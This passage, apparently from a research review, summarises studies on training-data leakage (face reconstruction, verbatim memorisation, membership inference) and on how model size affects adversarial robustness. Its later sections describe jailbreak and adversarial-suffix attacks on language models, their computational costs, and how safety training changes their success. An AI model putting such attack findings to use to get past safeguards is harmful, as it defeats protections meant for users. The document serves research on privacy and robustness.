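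Whether adversarial training makes faces easier to reconstruct than ordinary training depends on the judge. The robust judge ranks the adversarially trained networks as the most exposed, while the ordinary judge and FaceNet rank the undefended one first. The researchers treat neither version of Inception-v3 as definitive. A robust judge may recognise visible facial structure that the ordinary one misses, or it may share quirks with networks trained the same way, a problem Ho and colleagues found with ordinary judges. The deliberately fragile network leaks least under every judge, so the evidence for that half of the claim is stronger.

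Robustness might help an attacker through its effect on the gradients. In adversarially trained networks, the gradients trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of a face, and a generator that can draw only faces can follow them. But a direct measure of how well the gradients match the changes the generator can make to an image predicted leakage poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.085 on the 32 networks.

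### People, classes and attackers without the parameters

These attacks recover the likeness of a class rather than a particular photograph. They harm people when each class is a person, but reconstructing a typical truck from a CIFAR-10 network exposes nobody. Torp and colleagues also tested a dataset of 120 dog breeds, where anti-adversarial training cut the attack's success against ResNet-152 from 82.0% to 38.6%, a weaker effect than on faces. Neither 2026 study ran a membership attack, so a network that resists face reconstruction may still reveal which photographs it trained on. The 2019 experiments traced membership leakage to how closely a network fits its attacked training pictures, and the networks with shuffled labels show that the two kinds of leakage can differ greatly.

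The leakage also depends on white-box access. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Privacy* that stable predictions can protect against an attacker who sees only the predicted label. Such an attacker makes small changes to a synthetic picture and uses the label flips to decide what to change next. The defence adds random noise to many copies of each query and returns the most common label, so small changes rarely flip the answer. On a face classifier, this cut the attack's success from 73% to 4%. A milder setting cut it to 21% while the classifier kept 98.4% accuracy, whereas training with differential privacy had to lower accuracy to 61.7% for similar protection. The defence is applied only when the network answers a query, so an attacker who has the parameters can bypass it and attack the underlying network directly.

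## Size, memorisation and robustness in language models

A language model can reproduce passages of its training text word for word, whereas an attacker who inverts a face classifier gets a likeness at best. The model predicts the next token from the tokens before it, and generates text by repeating this step. Developers have released several families of models that differ in size but were trained on the same text, so researchers can study the effect of size without training their own models.

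### Text reproduced word for word

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. They prompted each model with the beginning of a passage from the Pile and let it continue with the most likely token at every step. They counted the passage as extractable if the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, matched the original exactly.

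Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the extractable share of passages by 19 percentage points. Passages were also easier to extract when they occurred more often in the Pile or when the prompt was longer. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

These shares come from a sample that deliberately over-represents long and often repeated passages. In a random sample with prompts of 950 tokens, the smallest model completed 4% of the passages and the largest 7%. GPT-2 XL, which had trained on different text, completed 2%, so some passages are predictable enough that a model can complete them without memorising them.

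Larger models are better at predicting text they have not memorised. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) reports that larger models had more extractable passages and more memorised ones, but that the memorised ones made up a smaller share. Counting extractable text therefore overstates how much more a large model has memorised. Counting only exact matches understates it, because this misses continuations that differ slightly from the original. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) includes these continuations. It finds that larger Llama 2 models, up to 70 billion parameters, reproduce more passages from books and are also more likely to reproduce the passages that smaller models already could.

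Size predicts memorisation much less well across model families. Carlini and colleagues found that even a 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. The OPT developers had removed duplicates from their training text, which also overlapped only partly with the Pile, so the researchers couldn't tell which difference mattered.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, made this comparison in a controlled experiment. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training text a randomly chosen number of times, from 0 to 256. The larger model memorised more at every repetition count. At the same size and repetition count, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion. The final model did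 not retain text inserted only in the first quarter of training.

### How much a parameter can store

A model of a given size can store only so much, which helps to explain why more text protects each passage. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit using text without any patterns to learn. Their sequences had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Choosing one of 2,048 tokens takes 11 bits, so writing down a whole sequence takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. With the help of a model that gives the sequence a probability of p, it takes only −log₂ p bits. The model has therefore stored

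704 + log₂ p

bits about the sequence. A model that has learned nothing gives it a probability of 2^(−704) and has stored zero bits, while a model that can recite it with certainty has stored all 704.

As Morris and colleagues added sequences to the training set, the total number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at a limit roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The limit averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for 16-bit weights and 3.83 for 32-bit weights, which they summarise as about 3.6. Depth and width made little difference beyond their effect on the number of parameters. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored 25 million bits, or about 36,000 random sequences.

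The figure varies with the model and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the same kind of test to other small models and gets 0.78 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a finished model, and gets 2.00 bits for one of them. That is a lower bound, partly because training was short. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range of earlier estimates at 2 to 4 bits.

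Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text. The models memorised individual passages until they had no capacity left. After that, a model could lower its loss further only by storing patterns that many passages share, so it predicted new text better and memorised less about each passage.

An example shows how little room is left in practice. Suppose that a model with 8 billion parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens, as one of Meta's Llama 3 models did:

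1. Its capacity is 8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.
2. That leaves 28.8 billion / 15 trillion = 0.0019 bits for each training token.
3. A passage of 50 tokens therefore gets about 0.1 bits on average.

If the model's general knowledge of language lets it store a passage in 2 bits per token (an assumption for this example), reciting 50 tokens still takes 100 stored bits. The model could then memorise at most about one passage in a thousand, even if it stored nothing else. A model eight times as large could memorise less than one in a hundred. If the 8-billion-parameter model were instead trained on only 5 billion tokens, it would have 5.8 bits of capacity per token and could store the whole text. A large model trained on a lot of text may therefore have room to memorise only a smaller share of its training text than a small model trained on much less.

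The calculation gives an average, so it does not rule out memorisation of any particular passage. One in a thousand of 300 billion passages is still about 300 million, and the Hubble experiments suggest that passages that are repeated or come late in training are the most likely to be among them.

### Membership inference as the training text grows

Morris and colleagues also tested the simple loss threshold as a membership attack. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of members found with the share of "member" guesses that are right, and treated 0.5 as the score from guessing. They fitted a curve to results from smaller models to predict this score from the amount of text relative to capacity, then checked it on a model with 1.56 billion parameters. With 19 million training sequences, or about 0.8 tokens per parameter, the score was 0.96 (predicted 0.95). With 77 million it was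 0.71 (predicted 0.75), and with 171 million, about 7 tokens per parameter, it was 0.55, as predicted. The curve predicts that the attack does no better than guessing at 100 or more tokens per parameter. The Llama model in the example had almost 1,900.

A stronger attack reveals more leakage. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to run LiRA on language models. They trained each target model on 20 tokens per parameter in a single pass through the text, which is close to common practice. In the table, an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

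| Parameters | Training tokens | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.2 billion | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 2.8 billion | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 6.0 billion | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 9.8 billion | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 12.1 billion | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 20.4 billion | 0.553 |

Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal results at every size, because the amount of training text grew with the number of parameters. The results were uneven, possibly because of small differences between training runs, but did not rise steadily with size. When the researchers trained every size on the same 8.3 million texts, the attack's true positive rate rose steadily with size. Song and colleagues also used a fixed training set when they found that wider image networks leaked more.

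The attack became much stronger when models trained on the same text repeatedly. Against a model with 44 million parameters, its AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the training text and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. Against a model with 140 million parameters, its AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes.

Membership leakage and verbatim leakage were largely separate. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the likeliest members, 713 were members, but the researchers couldn't extract any of them with meaningful probability. Extracting even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

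The weaker attacks do about as badly on publicly released models as the curve of Morris and colleagues predicts. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tests existing attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none has an AUC significantly above 0.5. All Pythia sizes trained on about 300 billion tokens, so even the 2.8-billion-parameter model had more than 100 tokens per parameter. Repeated text is easier to detect. In the largest Hubble model, the AUC was between 0.52 and 0.58 for text inserted once and at least 0.98 for text inserted 64 times.

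Fine-tuning can make leakage a problem again. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that fine-tuning uses much smaller datasets than pretraining, often for several passes, so each example leaves a much stronger trace in the model. In this respect, an image network trained on CIFAR-10 resembles a fine-tuned language model more than a pretrained one.

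### Size and robustness without adversarial training

Attackers might try to get a message past a spam filter built on a language model, or to make a chat model answer a request it was trained to refuse, which is called a jailbreak. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, mostly studied classifiers, because a wrong label is easier to recognise than a harmful answer. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion on tasks such as detecting spam. They then used automated attacks that added a short string to each text to change the model's label. They attacked only texts that the model had labelled correctly, so a model could not look more robust just because it was more accurate on unaltered texts.

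Larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that compared the lengths of two words.

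Results from 2026 are similarly mixed:

- *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three reward models, which score the answers of other models. The one with 3 billion parameters was generally harder to fool than those with 1 or 8 billion.
- *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) studies models that search document collections. On one dataset, the success rate of planted documents fell from 25.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% at 8 billion, but on another the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 8-billion one.
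- *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) gives 21 models prompts in which some of the worked examples have wrong labels. Tolerance for wrong labels grew with capacity. Models with less than 70% accuracy on clean prompts had almost none, so some of the gain comes from being able to do the task at all.

### What attack and defence cost

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or rose, whereas adversarial training of image networks usually lowers it.

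Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given robustness, but more computation overall because each round required more. Larger models that started out more robust kept their advantage after adversarial training, but the advantage did not grow. In image networks, by contrast, robust accuracy rose with width only after adversarial training.

The researchers also asked how much an attacker must spend to succeed 2% of the time after a given amount of adversarial training. For a model of fixed size, the relation was roughly

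attack cost ∝ (defence cost)^s, with s < 1,

so if both sides double their computation, the attacker gains. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender would have to spend four times as much to double the attacker's cost. With larger models, the curves moved in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently large model could eventually cost more to attack than to defend, but this extrapolates well beyond the sizes they tested.

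For chat models, the benefit of size depends on the attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the computation needed to make half of a set of jailbreak attempts succeed. They compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model under an attack that uses the model's parameters and needs a lot of computation, and one that uses ready-made prompts and needs little. Computation is in trillions of arithmetic operations, and the success rates are for the full attack budget.

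| Parameters | Cost, expensive attack | Cost, cheap attack | Success, expensive attack | Success, cheap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 13.4 | 81% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 22.8 | 73% | 94% |

The more compute-intensive attack needed 20 times as much computation against the largest model as against the smallest, and the less intensive one needed 2.8 times as much. Most of the twentyfold increase arises because the largest model has 14 times as many parameters and so takes more computation to run. An attacker who can choose will use the less intensive attack, against which size offered little protection.

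Attackers can also use language models to write their prompts. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. Attacks became much less successful once the target was more capable than the attacker, but more capable models were also better attackers. Any protection a model gets from its own capability therefore shrinks as attackers get access to better models.

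### Where the parallel with image networks fails

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the argument that robustness takes capacity both depend on a fixed limit: an attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that jailbreaks have no comparable limit. An attacker may write any prompt, because developers want none to produce a harmful answer. Deciding whether an answer is harmful also takes judgement, and researchers often use another language model to do it.

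The classifiers studied by Howe and colleagues come closest to the image setting, because the attacker could add only a few tokens, but their defence still depended on where the string was added. The models were trained on attacks that put the string at the end of the text. When the attacker moved it slightly forward, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When the attacker put it at the beginning, no model size reliably withstood the attack.

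Large language models also have far fewer parameters relative to their training data than image classifiers do. A WRN-28-10 has about 700 parameters for every CIFAR-10 training picture and may process each picture 200 times, so it can fit them all, even under attack. A large language model has many training tokens per parameter and usually passes through its text once. It can't fit most individual passages closely, which is why average membership leakage can stay low even in models far larger than any image network discussed so far.

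Developers of language models also add most of the protection against attacks after pretraining, and this later training can matter more than size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested one model with 8 billion parameters at successive stages of training. The low-compute attack succeeded every time against the pretrained model and 50% of the time after fine-tuning on example conversations. The rate rose to 67% after further training on people's preferences between answers, and to 90% after training that rewards verifiably correct answers. Comparing finished models by size therefore mixes the effects of size and safety training. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) finds no significant correlation between size and attack success across seven chat models. The attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and 30.8% of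 the time against a Llama model with 3 billion.

Safety training is a form of fine-tuning, so its examples may be more exposed to membership inference than the pretraining text. Pythia is the only model family here that researchers have tested for both leakage and robustness, but CheckMIABench attacked the pretrained models and Howe and colleagues defended fine-tuned classifiers. Researchers do not seem to have published membership attacks on language models before and after adversarial training, as Song and colleagues did for image networks in 2019.
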